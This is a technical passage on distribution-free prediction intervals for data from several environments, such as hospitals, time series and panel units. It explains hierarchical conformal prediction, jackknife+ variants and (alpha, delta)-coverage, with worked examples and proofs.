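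Worst-case bounds can make the interval much wider than the full conformal set. *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) addresses this for kernel regression with a ridge penalty. The method also fits one model and returns a region that contains the full conformal set, so coverage remains at least 1−α. It works with smooth losses other than squared error, including ones for robust and quantile regression. For sufficiently smooth losses, Razafindrakoto et al. estimate how each prediction would change and bound only the error of that estimate, which gives a tighter region. They also prove limits on how much larger the region can be than the full conformal set.

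## What changes when the data come from several environments

The guarantees so far assume that the training data and the test point are exchangeable. Suppose we have records for 2,000 patients from ten hospitals and want to predict how long another patient will stay. Whether the assumption holds depends on which hospital this patient comes from.

- **The same pool.** We draw all the training patients and the test patient at random from the combined records of the ten hospitals.
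- **A new environment from the same population.** The patient is at an eleventh hospital, which we chose in the same way as the other ten.
- **An unrelated environment.** The ten hospitals are all in large cities, and the patient is at a rural clinic.

If the patient comes from the same pool, the ordinary guarantee holds however much the hospitals differ, because Barber and colleagues require only exchangeable data. Coverage is then an average over the hospitals, so with ten hospitals of equal size it could be 95% at nine and 45% at the tenth. An analyst who cares about one hospital in particular can build a valid interval from that hospital's data alone. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) compares this approach with one that also uses information from the other groups.

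If the patient comes from an unrelated environment, we cannot determine from the training data alone how large the errors will be, and we need other assumptions, which a later section discusses. The rest of this section is about new environments from the same population as the training environments. A guarantee is possible in this case, but leaving out one point at a time does not provide it.

### Why pooled data are not enough

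Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so their responses are correlated. The test patient is the only one from the eleventh hospital, so this patient's response is not correlated with any response in the training data. Swapping the test patient with a training patient would change the pattern of correlations, so the 2,001 patients are not exchangeable. Dunn and colleagues note that exchangeability fails as soon as one training group contributes more than one observation.

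If each hospital contributed one patient, the pooled data would be exchangeable again, and every method described so far would keep its guarantee. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, call this the trivial special case. We could produce this case by keeping one randomly chosen patient from each hospital, but that would leave only ten of the 2,000 data points.

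### What a leave-one-out residual measures

When we leave out one patient, the other patients from the same hospital stay in the training data. The residual therefore measures the error for a new patient at a known hospital, which can be much smaller than the error at a new hospital.

For example, suppose that each response is the sum of a hospital effect with variance 4 and individual noise with variance 1, both normal and independent. The inputs identify the hospital, and the model predicts the response of the nearest training point. For a left-out patient, this neighbour is at the same hospital. The two responses share the hospital effect, which cancels, so the error is the difference between two noise terms and has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The jackknife's margin for a 90% target is therefore about 1.645 × √2 = 2.33.

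For a patient at a new hospital, the nearest neighbour is at a different hospital, and we assume the two hospitals' effects are unrelated. The error now also includes the difference between the two effects, so its variance is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. A margin of 2.33 covers only about 54% of such errors. More patients from the same ten hospitals would not help, because the leave-one-out residuals would still have variance 2.

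The jackknife+ has the same problem. Only one of its 2,000 models, the one fitted without the nearest neighbour, makes a different prediction at the test input, so its interval is almost the same as the jackknife's. The 80% guarantee does not apply to these data, so coverage of 54% does not contradict it. Even the jackknife-minmax covers only about 65%. Its interval also includes the response of the second-nearest neighbour, but this neighbour is usually at the same hospital as the nearest one. The model is stable in the sense defined earlier, but stability only ensures that the leave-one-out models make similar predictions, and here those predictions are for the wrong hospital.

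Random folds and random splits don't solve the problem either. Ten-fold CV+ leaves out about a tenth of each hospital's patients and trains on the rest. Split conformal prediction with patients split randomly in half also calibrates on hospitals that appear in the training half. In the example, both methods have a margin of about 2.33.

### Leaving out whole environments

To measure the error at a new hospital, we have to leave out all patients from one hospital at a time. Let f̂₋ₑ be the model fitted to all training environments except environment e. We compute its absolute error on every observation in e. Doing this for all m environments takes m fits. In the example, every left-out patient's nearest neighbour is then at a different hospital. The errors have variance 10, so the margin is 1.645 × √10 = 5.20, and coverage at a new hospital returns to 90%.

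This calculation assumes many hospitals. With ten, we would have 2,000 residuals but only ten hospital effects, so the estimated margin could be far from 5.20. Adding hospitals would improve the estimate much more than adding patients.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses residuals of this kind in two applications. In the first, the environments are 15 electrodes that measure dopamine, with about 20,000 measurements each. The electrodes differ in how they were built and in the experimental setup. The aim is to predict from an electrode the model has never seen, but leaving out a single measurement would keep about 20,000 others from the same electrode in the training data. In the second, the environments are 219 wildlife cameras with an average of 874 images each. The cameras differ in lighting, angle, background and the animals that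 pass by.

How badly pointwise residuals mislead depends on how much the model learns about individual environments. Suppose that we predict the average response of all training patients instead of copying a neighbour. With ten equally large hospitals and enough patients to ignore the noise in the averages, the error variances are:

| Model | Leaving out one patient | Leaving out one hospital | At a new hospital |
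|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Overall average | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

For the overall average, the pointwise residuals are only slightly too small, because each hospital has little influence on its own prediction. The table also shows that an analyst who compares the two models by leaving out single patients would choose the nearest neighbour, which is much worse at a new hospital.

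### The same problem in time series

Observations close together in time can contain information about each other's responses, as can patients at one hospital. Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Leave a Window Out*, simulated a sequence in which each value is the sum of two random shocks, one shared with the previous value and one shared with the next, and predicted the next value from the current one. At the end of the sequence, half of what determines the next value is a shock that has not yet affected any observation. But when the jackknife leaves out a point in the middle, later training points still contain information about the corresponding shock. The left-out point is therefore easier to predict than the test point, and the residuals are too small. For several models, the jackknife covered less than its target of 90% of responses, and the shortfall grew with the number of components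 in each observation.

For each time k, the leave-a-window-out method fits a model without the observations from k to k+τ and computes the model's error at time k. It then computes the interval from these errors as in the jackknife, which is the case τ = 0. The window extends only forwards because only past observations are available at the test point.

The main result applies to stationary sequences, meaning that their distribution does not change over time, if the dependence between observations fades with distance. After a small widening, the interval has coverage of at least

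1 − α − 5√(ν + (2τ+2)/n + 2β(τ)).

Here ν is the probability that removing randomly placed blocks of about τ observations changes the error at the test point by more than a chosen tolerance. The term β(τ) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of τ observations. A longer window reduces β(τ) but increases the other two terms. No method currently chooses τ from the data and keeps the guarantee, so Jiang and colleagues suggest a window at least as long as the expected dependence.

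For the simulated sequence, a sharper bound of 1 − α − 2√ν − (τ+1)/n holds. The proof places the sequence on a circle, with τ unobserved points between the test point and the start of the data. Each point's error comes from a model fitted without that point and the τ points after it. For the test point, those τ points are the unobserved ones, so its model is the full model. Rotating the circle does not change the distribution of the data, so the test error is equally likely to have any rank among the errors. Stability then limits the difference between these errors and the ones we can compute.

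Like the other stability bounds, this one is pessimistic. With 200 points, τ = 5 and a model that averages the two nearest neighbours, ν is at most 0.06 and the bound guarantees only 38% coverage. In the simulation, coverage stayed close to 90%, and the prediction regions were smaller than those of split conformal prediction. On data from solar power plants, with a ten-nearest-neighbour model, the jackknife's coverage fell well below 90%, while that of leave-a-window-out was close to 90%.

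Another simulation is closer to the hospital example. The sequence consists of epochs with an average length of 20 observations. All observations in an epoch have the same input, and their average response equals the length of the epoch. The model predicts from the number of training points that share the test point's input. This count is nearly the full length of the epoch for a left-out point in the middle of the data, but it is usually too low for the test point, whose epoch is still under way. The jackknife again covered far too few responses for most models. Removing the window reduced the problem because it cut the earlier epochs short as well.

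In both settings, the data that we leave out with a training point should match the data that are missing for the test point. To predict the next value in a sequence, we also leave out the values that come soon after the training point, and to predict for a patient at a new hospital, we leave out every patient from the training patient's hospital.

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether a version of the jackknife+ could remove the stability condition for time series. The condition can be removed when the data come from several environments, because whole environments can be exchangeable even when single observations are not.

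### The two-layer sampling model

We model the data in two layers. We first draw each environment from a population of environments, which determines its distribution Pₑ and its number of observations nₑ. We then draw nₑ observations from Pₑ. The test environment, number m+1, comes from the same population as the m training environments.

The guarantees need only a weaker property, which Lee and colleagues call hierarchical exchangeability. It has two parts:

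- Reordering whole environments, each with all its observations, does not change the joint distribution of the data.
- Reordering the observations within an environment does not change it either.

Random-effects models, long used for grouped data, have the same two layers but usually assume a particular form for the distributions, such as normal. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) discusses a Bayesian version, in which each group has its own parameters and a shared prior lets data from one group affect the estimates for the others. Hierarchical exchangeability allows any distribution in either layer. It also allows large hospitals to differ systematically from small ones, as long as the new hospital comes from the same mix as the training hospitals.

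The assumption about environments is the harder one to satisfy. It is reasonable if a researcher picks eleven hospitals at random from a national list and uses ten for training, but doubtful if ten hospitals volunteered for a study and the eleventh did not. With only ten hospitals, the researcher can hardly tell from the data which case applies.

Having a few observations from the new environment can also break the symmetry. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) consider a survey that has completed a few interviews in a new area and needs an interval for the next respondent. Adding the new area to the others is not valid, because its number of interviews depends on when we make the prediction, while the other areas' sizes may have arisen differently. Their method restores the symmetry by giving the new area the size of a randomly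 chosen training area.

### Two kinds of coverage in a new environment

Coverage can now mean two different things. *Hierarchical coverage* concerns a single observation from the new environment:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where (X, Y) is one observation from environment m+1. The probability averages over the training data, the choice of the new environment and the choice of the observation within it.

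Duchi and colleagues propose a second definition for analysts who will make many predictions in the same new environment. The intervals have *(α, δ)-coverage* if

P(the intervals cover at least a share 1−α of the nₘ₊₁ observations in environment m+1) ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the intervals must cover at least 90% of the observations in at least 95% of new environments, again averaging over training data. The environments have to be exchangeable, but the observations within an environment do not, so they can form a time series, for example.

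Hierarchical coverage of 90% can hide an environment where the intervals never work. The table compares this case with two others, for hospitals with so many patients that chance variation within each one hardly matters:

| Coverage at different hospitals | Average coverage | Share of hospitals with at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% at nine in ten, 0% at the tenth | 90% | 90% |
| 100% at half, 80% at the other half | 90% | 50% |
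| 95% at nine in ten, 0% at the tenth | 85.5% | 90% |

With α = δ = 0.1, (α, δ)-coverage also allows complete failure at one hospital in ten, but the analyst can choose a smaller δ to rule this out. Neither definition implies the other at the same α. In the second row, hierarchical coverage is 90%, but half of the hospitals have coverage below 90%. In the third row, (0.1, 0.1)-coverage holds, but average coverage is below 90%.

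Each definition still implies a weaker form of the other if the observations within an environment are exchangeable. (α, δ)-coverage ensures average coverage of at least (1−α)(1−δ), which is 81% when both are 0.1. Conversely, Lee and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that if the average miss rate is α, the miss rate exceeds cα in at most a share 1/c of cases. If hospitals have an average miss rate of 10%, for example, at most one in five can have a miss rate above 50%. Getting (0.1, 0.1)-coverage this way would require average coverage of 99%.

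In the nearest-neighbour example, the margin of 5.20 gives 90% hierarchical coverage. If all patients at a new hospital have their nearest neighbours at the same training hospital, they share the same difference between the two hospital effects. When this difference is small, nearly every interval contains the response, and when it is above 5.20, fewer than half do. About 77% of new hospitals would have coverage of at least 90%, and about 7% would have coverage below 50%. For 90% of new hospitals to have coverage of at least 90%, the margin would have to be about 6.46.

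(α, δ)-coverage is harder to achieve in small environments because it depends on the fraction of actual observations that the intervals cover. If a new hospital has only five patients, covering at least 90% of them means covering all five. Intervals that cover each patient independently with probability 90% would cover all five only 59% of the time.

One might want the (α, δ) guarantee to hold for every given environment rather than on average over environments. Duchi and colleagues prove a limit on this for prediction sets whose size does not vary within an environment. If no single environment has positive probability, sets with this guarantee must be infinitely large with probability at least 1−δ for almost every environment. Useful coverage at every input is impossible for the same reason.

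## Intervals for one observation from a new environment

One way to get hierarchical coverage is to keep only one randomly chosen patient from each training hospital. The methods in this section use more of the data.

### Subsampling and pooling

Dunn and colleagues proposed four methods. They are easiest to compare in the split conformal form that Lee and colleagues give them. We fit a model to some environments and compute its absolute errors on every observation in the others, which are called the calibration environments. The methods differ in how they turn these errors into a margin around the prediction.

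- Subsampling once draws one error at random from each calibration environment and applies the rank argument to them. Coverage is at least 1−α, but the margin depends on the draw.
- Repeated subsampling makes many such draws. Each draw gives a p-value for every candidate response, and the method averages these p-values. Averaging costs a factor of 2, so Dunn and colleagues prove coverage of only 1−2α, although it was about 1−α in their simulations.
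- CDF pooling finds the share of errors below a given margin in each environment and averages these shares, with equal weight for every environment. It uses the smallest margin for which the average reaches 1−α. Coverage approaches 1−α as the number of environments grows, but the original theorem guarantees nothing for a fixed number.
- Double conformal finds a margin for each environment at level 1−α/2, and then takes a 1−α/2 quantile of these margins across environments. It guarantees 1−α but is wasteful. A finite 90% interval requires at least 19 calibration environments with at least 19 observations each, and in simulations without inputs the method covered nearly every response.

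To see how much the random draw matters, Dunn and colleagues computed the 90% interval at the same input 1,000 times from one data set with 100 subjects and 100 observations per subject. The upper end varied between 1.6 and 3.6 with a single subsample, but only between 2.4 and 2.7 with 100 subsamples per interval. They recommend CDF pooling to analysts who can accept an asymptotic guarantee, and repeated subsampling to everyone else.

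### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), which Lee and colleagues introduced, uses every calibration error and has a guarantee of 1−α for any number of environments. With m₁ calibration environments, it works as follows:

1. Give each error in environment e a weight of 1/((m₁+1)nₑ), so that every environment has a total weight of 1/(m₁+1), whatever its size.
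2. Put the remaining weight of 1/(m₁+1) at infinity, in place of the unknown errors in the new environment.
3. Add up the weights from the smallest error upwards. The margin is the error at which the total first reaches 1−α.

Suppose that there are four calibration hospitals and the target is 70%:

| Hospital | Errors | Weight of each error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5, 2.0 | 0.10 |
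| C | 0.2, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 4.0 | 0.04 |
| D | 1.5, 2.5 | 0.10 |

The errors up to 2.5 have a total weight of 0.56. The single patient from hospital A raises the total by 0.20 to 0.76, so the margin is 3.0. CDF pooling puts no weight at infinity and gives each hospital a weight of 0.25. The errors up to 2.5 then have a total weight of 0.70, so the margin is smaller.

To see why HCP covers at least 1−α, suppose we also knew all the errors in the new environment. We give each of the m₁+1 environments the same weight, split that weight evenly among its observations, and take the weighted 1−α quantile of all the errors. Reordering the environments, or the observations within one of them, doesn't change this quantile. Under hierarchical exchangeability, the test observation is therefore like one chosen by picking an environment at random and then an observation within it. Its error is at most the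 quantile with probability at least 1−α. In practice we don't know the new environment's errors, so HCP places their weight at infinity. This can only increase the quantile, and so the coverage. If errors from different environments are never equal, coverage is at most 1 − α + 2/(m₁+1).

The same argument gives better guarantees for two of the older methods. Lee and colleagues show that CDF pooling is the same as running HCP with a slightly larger miscoverage level, so its coverage is at least 1 − α − (1−α)/(m₁+1). Repeated subsampling is the same as running HCP on resampled calibration data, so its coverage is at least 1 − α, without the factor of 2 in the original guarantee. These results also require the environment sizes to be exchangeable, which the original theorems did not.

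Lee and colleagues compared the methods in 500 simulated data sets with an 80% target, using half of the environments for calibration. The table gives average coverage and average interval width:

| Method | 20 environments, 2 observations each | 100 environments, 5 observations each |
|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5%, width 5.42 | 81.3%, width 3.84 |
| CDF pooling | 76.6%, width 4.36 | 79.5%, width 3.69 |
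| Subsampling once | 81.8%, width 4.82 | 80.5%, width 3.85 |

With only ten calibration environments, HCP is too cautious, and a single subsample gives shorter intervals with coverage close to the target. But HCP's results vary less from one data set to the next. With 100 environments, the standard errors that Lee and colleagues report imply that the standard deviation of coverage between data sets was about 3 percentage points for HCP and almost 6 for subsampling once.

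### The hierarchical jackknife+

HCP does not train on the calibration environments, which is a large sacrifice when there are only ten hospitals. Full conformal prediction would avoid it, but the hierarchical version has to try every possible set of observations from the new environment, and Lee and colleagues consider it of theoretical interest only. Their practical alternative is a jackknife+ that leaves out whole environments:

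1. For each of the m environments, fit f̂₋ₑ to all the others.
2. Compute the residual Rₑᵢ = |Yₑᵢ − f̂₋ₑ(Xₑᵢ)| for every observation i in environment e.
3. At a test input x, give each value f̂₋ₑ(x) + Rₑᵢ a weight of 1/((m+1)nₑ) and put the remaining 1/(m+1) at plus infinity. The upper end is the value at which the total weight, counted from the smallest value, first reaches 1−α.
4. Do the same with the values f̂₋ₑ(x) − Rₑᵢ and minus infinity, counting down from the largest value, to get the lower end.

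With one observation per environment, this is the ordinary jackknife+. (Anyone implementing the method should note that Duchi and colleagues print the upper end with α and minus infinity in place of 1−α and plus infinity. The guarantee below is for the original formula.)

Suppose that the errors in the table of four hospitals are residuals of this kind, and that the models trained without hospital A, B, C or D predict 10.4, 10.5, 9.5 and 10.1 at x, respectively. To find the upper end of the interval, add each residual to the prediction of the model that left out its hospital. The sums up to 12.6 have a total weight of 0.56, and the next sum, hospital A's 10.4 + 3.0 = 13.4, takes the total past 0.70, so the upper end is 13.4. Subtracting the residuals instead gives a lower end of 10.4 − 3.0 = 7.4. The one patient from hospital A determines both ends, while the largest residual, 4.0, belongs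 to one of five patients at hospital C and has too little weight to affect the interval.

The interval covers the response with probability at least 1−2α, and the proof uses a weighted version of the tournament. For each pair of observations from different environments, the one with the larger error under the model fitted without either environment wins. Observations from the same environment aren't compared. An observation is strange if the observations it beats have a total weight of at least 1−α. As before, if the interval misses the response, the test observation is strange.

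Let s be the total weight of all strange observations. Each fails to beat observations with a total weight of at most α. In any pair of strange observations, at least one fails to beat the other, so on average a strange observation fails to beat at least half of the strange weight. Therefore s/2 ≤ α, so s ≤ 2α. By hierarchical exchangeability, the probability that the test observation is strange is the expected value of s, which is at most 2α.

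HCP avoids the factor of 2 because it has only one model, so cycles cannot occur.

### What few environments cost

The finite values in these formulas have a total weight of m/(m+1), which is at least 1−α only if α is at least 1/(m+1). Otherwise the interval is the whole line, no matter how many patients each hospital has. To guarantee 90% coverage from the bound 1−2α, we have to set α to 0.05, which requires at least 19 environments.

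A closer count shows that nine training environments are enough to guarantee 90% coverage. With α = 0.1, each environment, including the new one, has a weight of 0.1. A strange observation must beat observations with a total weight of 0.9, so it must beat every observation outside its own environment. Two observations from different environments cannot both do this, so all the strange observations are in one environment and their total weight is at most 0.1. Coverage is therefore at least 90% rather than 80%. In general, because observations from the same environment never beat each other, the strange weight is at most 2α − 1/(m+1). With 19 environments and α = 0.05, the guarantee is 95%.

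This favours the jackknife+ over HCP when there are few environments. If we split ten hospitals into five for training and five for calibration, HCP cannot give a finite interval for a coverage target above 5/6, about 83%. A 90% target would require nine hospitals for calibration and leave one for training. The jackknife+ trains each model on nine hospitals and calibrates on all ten. With α = 1/11, it guarantees coverage of 10/11, about 91%.

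A finite interval can still be very wide. Mallick and colleagues point out that the weight at infinity pushes the HCP margin to a higher quantile of the errors we can see. For a 90% target, the margin has to cover a share 0.9(m₁+1)/m₁ of their weight. The last column of the table applies this to the earlier nearest-neighbour example, where errors at a new hospital are normal with variance 10 and the ideal margin is 5.20:

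| Calibration environments | Share of weighted errors covered | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | the largest error |
| 10 | 99% | 8.15 |
| 20 | 94.5% | 6.07 |
| 50 | 91.8% | 5.50 |
| 100 | 90.9% | 5.34 |

These margins assume that the observed errors match the true distribution, which is optimistic for ten hospitals. Adding patients at the same hospitals does not lower the required share. With nine hospitals, more patients would tend to widen the interval, since the margin is the largest of all the errors.

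### One error per unit: panel data

Coverage guarantees also change in large steps when there are few units. Liu and Xu (2026) show this in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* for panel data, which follow the same units over time. In one example, they use 38 control states to estimate how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without Proposition 99, the state's tobacco control programme.

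For each control state, the method hides that state's sales in the year of interest and fits a model to the other control states. The model then predicts sales in both the hidden state and California, and the size of its error on the hidden state is used as the margin around its prediction for California. The jackknife+ rule combines these 38 intervals into one, and subtracting that interval from California's actual sales gives an interval for the programme's effect.

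Each state provides one error, so the earlier bound for the ordinary jackknife+ applies. With N units including California, an interval from the q-th smallest lower endpoint to the q-th largest upper endpoint misses with probability at most (2q−1)/N. Liu and Xu take the largest q for which this does not exceed the miss rate the analyst will accept:

| Control units | Guaranteed coverage, 90% target | Guaranteed coverage, 95% target |
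|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | no finite interval |
| 16 | 94.1% | no finite interval |
| 19 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 29 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| 38 | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| 49 | 90.0% | 98.0% |

With a 90% target and 9 to 28 controls, the interval runs from the smallest lower endpoint to the largest upper endpoint. Its guaranteed coverage rises from 90% with 9 controls to 96.6% with 28. The 29th control allows q = 2, so the interval can exclude the most extreme value at each end, and the guarantee falls back to 90%. With 19 controls, the intervals for 90% and 95% targets are identical. Liu and Xu therefore recommend that analysts with small panels report the guaranteed coverage along with the interval.

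For California, the estimated effect averaged 19.5 fewer packs per person over 1989–2000. The jackknife+ interval runs from −45.0 to 6.0 and includes zero. Full conformal prediction has the same guarantee of 92.3%, but its interval runs from −35.1 to −4.0 and excludes zero. The leave-one-out predictions hardly differ, so the jackknife+ margin is close to the 95% quantile of the control states' errors, whereas full conformal prediction uses about the 90% quantile. Jackknife+ needs the higher quantile for the same guarantee because it has to allow for cycles, which probably don't occur in these data. Another example compares West Germany after reunification with 16 other countries. With so few units, both methods have to use the most extreme error, and their intervals are almost the same.

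The number of units can also shrink quickly when the question is about a group of them. Liu and Xu reanalysed a study of nine states that introduced election-day voter registration and 38 that never did. To cover the average effect across the nine states, they treat the nine as one block and compare it with blocks of nine control states, because an average of nine errors is not exchangeable with a single error. The 38 control states make only four such blocks, so the highest guarantee with a finite interval is 80%, and the 90% interval is the whole real line.

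All this assumes that the treated unit is no harder to predict than the controls. In simulations where the treated unit came from the same population as the controls, jackknife+ coverage was between 88.9% and 95.3%, against a target of 90%. In another simulation, a drifting trend affected the treated unit much more strongly than any of the 38 controls. Coverage fell to 21% for synthetic control, which predicts a unit from a weighted average of the others.

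Tuning the model can also break the symmetry. If the analyst chooses the model's settings by cross-validation on the control states alone, the settings depend on the controls' errors but not on California's. Liu and Xu advise fixing the settings in advance or choosing them by a rule that treats all units alike.

### Second-moment coverage

Lee and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee than hierarchical coverage for repeated measurements, where the same input has several responses. For example, a patient whose record is fixed may have several blood pressure readings. Each input and its responses form one environment.

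Let a(x) be the miss rate at input x, given the training data. Ordinary coverage requires only that the average of a(x) is at most α. *Second-moment coverage* requires that the average of a(x)² is at most α², which penalises high miss rates more heavily. If α = 0.1, the miss rate can exceed 50% at no more than one input in 25 under second-moment coverage, compared with one in five under ordinary coverage.

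Repeated measurements make this possible because two independent responses at the same input both fall outside the interval with probability a(x)². The interval misses both exactly when the smaller of the two errors exceeds the margin. Lee and colleagues' method, HCP², therefore takes the smaller error in every pair of responses at the same input and applies HCP to these values with α² in place of α. Inputs with only one response provide no pairs, so the guarantee averages over the kinds of input that have at least two. The jackknife+ version has the weaker bound 4α².

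HCP² can give a finite interval only if α² is at least 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration environments, so a 90% target requires at least 99 of them. One could also run ordinary HCP at level α², since a miss rate is never smaller than its square, but for the same target this would mean aiming for 99% coverage everywhere.

How much HCP² widens the intervals depends on how well the original intervals already adapt to the input. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 inputs with two responses each and used half for calibration. The target coverage was 80%, so the average squared miss rate should be at most 0.04. When the noise was five times as large at some inputs as at others, HCP with plain absolute errors missed 20% of responses, as intended, but its average squared miss rate was 0.111. HCP² reduced this to about 0.04 by making the intervals much wider, so they missed only 10% of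 responses. When the errors were divided by an estimate of the noise at each input, HCP already had an average squared miss rate of 0.041, and HCP² gave intervals of similar width.

The same pattern appeared in forecasts for the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that researchers use as a simple model of the atmosphere. Each environment consisted of 50 runs from slightly different versions of one starting state. For forecasts a short time ahead, HCP² increased the average width from 1.49 to 1.58. For forecasts ten times as far ahead, it more than doubled the average width, from 10.4 to 22.0. At that range, the average squared miss rate of HCP was 0.17, not far below its average miss rate of 0.23. The two would be equal if the intervals at each starting state either always missed or never did.

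### Using a few observations from the new environment

HCP cannot use the few observations that we may already have from the new environment. Mallick and colleagues combine them with the data from the other environments in a method that they call *generalized* HCP. With o early observations, it works as follows:

1. Select training environments with more than o observations, and fit a general model to the remaining ones.
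2. Pick one of the selected environments at random, give its size to the new environment and remove it from the calibration data.
3. In every selected environment and in the new one, use the first half of the o observations to adjust the general model to that environment. The simplest adjustment is to average its prediction with their mean response.
4. Compute the errors of the adjusted models on the other observations. Weight them as in HCP, and put only the unseen observations of the new environment at infinity.

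We use the borrowed size to calculate how many observations of the new environment are still unseen, and so how much weight to put at infinity. In a simulation with 20 environments of 21 observations each, HCP calibrated on ten of them and put 1/11 of the weight at infinity, which is more than 0.05, so no finite 95% interval existed. With 20 early observations, generalized HCP put only 1/110 at infinity. Its 95% intervals had an average width of 15.8 and covered 95% of responses.

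For a 90% target, where both methods give finite intervals, using 20 early observations reduced the average width from 33.5 to 13.6. Most of the reduction came from adjusting the model. When Mallick and colleagues used all the early observations for calibration and none for adjustment, the width was 26.7.

Generalized HCP guarantees coverage of 1−α if an environment's size is unrelated to its distribution, a condition HCP does not require. The condition holds only approximately in the census data Mallick and colleagues used to test the method, where the environments are areas of California and the response is the annual income of recent immigrants working full time. With 20 areas for training and a 90% target, the HCP intervals were about $531,000 wide on average and covered 98% of incomes. With 20 early observations from the new area, generalized HCP reduced the width to about $175,000 and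 covered 94%. Split conformal prediction using only those 20 observations gave intervals about $211,000 wide, and with 15 or fewer observations its intervals were infinite.

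## Covering most of the observations in a new environment

A hospital that adopts a prediction model will use it for hundreds of patients, and hierarchical coverage allows the intervals to fail for most of them. (α, δ)-coverage limits how often this happens by requiring that, with probability at least 1−δ, the intervals cover at least a share 1−α of the observations in the new environment. Mallick and colleagues call this batch coverage. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) states the corresponding goal for a batch of independent test points from a single distribution. Duchi and colleagues achieve (α, δ)-coverage in new environments by taking two quantiles, one within each environment and one across environments.

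### The split method

The simpler of their two methods fits only one model:

1. Divide the environments at random into training environments and m₁ calibration environments.
2. Fit f̂ to the training environments and compute its absolute errors on every observation in the calibration environments.
3. For each calibration environment e, let Sₑ be the ⌈(1−α)(nₑ+1)⌉-th smallest of its nₑ errors.
4. Let q be the ⌈(1−δ)(m₁+1)⌉-th smallest of the m₁ values Sₑ. The interval at x is f̂(x) ± q.

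Sₑ reduces each environment to one number, so the rank argument applies to environments as it did to observations. The calibration environments and the new one are exchangeable, so the new environment's value of S is at most q with probability at least 1−δ. When it is, the intervals cover at least ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ of the n observations there, which is more than a fraction 1−α of them. The observations within an environment need not be exchangeable, because the argument never reorders them.

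Double conformal prediction uses the same two quantiles, both at level α/2, to cover a single observation. It is conservative for that purpose because its guarantee counts every observation in a failed environment as a miss. Here the two levels have separate meanings, and the method is less conservative. If the values Sₑ are all different, the probability of covering ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ observations is at most 1 − δ + 1/(m₁+1).

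Either quantile can be infinite. At α = 0.1, Sₑ is infinite for a hospital with fewer than nine patients. If hospitals are small, an analyst can avoid this by using the ⌈(1−α)nₑ⌉-th smallest error, which is always finite and still gives (α, δ)-coverage. There is no such remedy for q, the quantile across hospitals, which is finite only if δ is at least 1/(m₁+1), however many patients each hospital has.

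With nine calibration hospitals and α = δ = 0.1, q is the largest of the nine values Sₑ. Hierarchical conformal prediction with a 90% target would use the largest of all the errors, so its intervals would be at least as wide. (0.1, 0.1)-coverage ensures an average coverage of only 81%, even though (α, δ)-coverage sounds like the stronger guarantee.

The probability 1−δ also averages over training data. If the hospitals are independent draws and q is the largest of nine values, the intervals succeed at 90% of new hospitals on average. But for about one training set in thirteen, they succeed at fewer than 75%.

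### Leaving out each environment in turn

The split method trains on only part of the environments, which is costly when there are few. The multi-environment jackknife-minmax uses all m environments for both training and calibration:

1. For each environment e, fit f̂₋ₑ to all the others and compute its absolute errors on every observation in e.
2. Let Sₑ be the ⌈(1−α)(nₑ+1)⌉-th smallest of these errors.
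3. Let q be the ⌈(1−δ)(m+1)⌉-th smallest of the m values Sₑ.
4. At a test input x, return the interval from minₑ f̂₋ₑ(x) − q to maxₑ f̂₋ₑ(x) + q.

We can reuse the numbers from the nine-point example by letting each point stand for a hospital and each residual for that hospital's Sₑ. Suppose that hospital 4 has 99 patients and α = 0.1. If the 90th smallest error on these patients is 2.0 for the model fitted without hospital 4, then S₄ = 2.0. With δ = 0.2, q is the eighth smallest of the nine values Sₑ, which is also 2.0. The predictions range from 7.5 to 13.0, so the interval is [5.5, 15.0], as before. But the guarantee is now that, with probability at least 80%, intervals built this way cover at least 90% of the patients at a new hospital.

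### What changes in the proof

The proof uses the tournament for the ordinary jackknife-minmax, with environments, including the new one, in place of data points. In the game between environments i and j, the model is fitted to all the others. Environment i's error, Rᵢⱼ, is the ⌈(1−α)(nᵢ+1)⌉-th smallest of the model's errors on environment i's observations. An environment is strange if it wins at least (1−δ)(m+1) games. By the earlier counting argument, the new environment is strange with probability at most δ.

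The remaining step is to show that an environment with too many misses is strange. Suppose the new hospital has 99 patients and α = 0.1. If the intervals cover fewer than 90 of them, they miss at least ten. Each missed response is more than q above the highest prediction or more than q below the lowest, so its error exceeds q under *every* leave-one-environment-out model. So under each model, at least ten of the 99 errors exceed q, which means the 90th smallest does too.

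So the new hospital's smallest error over all its games is above q. At least ⌈(1−δ)(m+1)⌉ training hospitals have an Sₑ of q or less. The new hospital beats all of those hospitals and is therefore strange.

### Why the jackknife+ version falls short

Extending the interval from the lowest and highest predictions looks too cautious. A natural alternative is to follow the jackknife+ and combine each prediction with the Sₑ of the environment left out:

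- lower end: the ⌊δ(m+1)⌋-th smallest of the values f̂₋ₑ(x) − Sₑ
- upper end: the ⌈(1−δ)(m+1)⌉-th smallest of the values f̂₋ₑ(x) + Sₑ

In the example with nine hospitals, this gives [7.8, 12.8] instead of [5.5, 15.0]. Duchi and colleagues have no proof that this version has (α, δ)-coverage, and it failed in their tests on the dopamine data except when 1−δ was large.

The proof fails because a missed response no longer necessarily has a large error under every model. With nine training hospitals and δ = 0.2, the response lies outside at least eight of the nine small intervals f̂₋ₑ(x) ± Sₑ, but it may lie inside the ninth. The hospital whose interval contains the response can differ from patient to patient.

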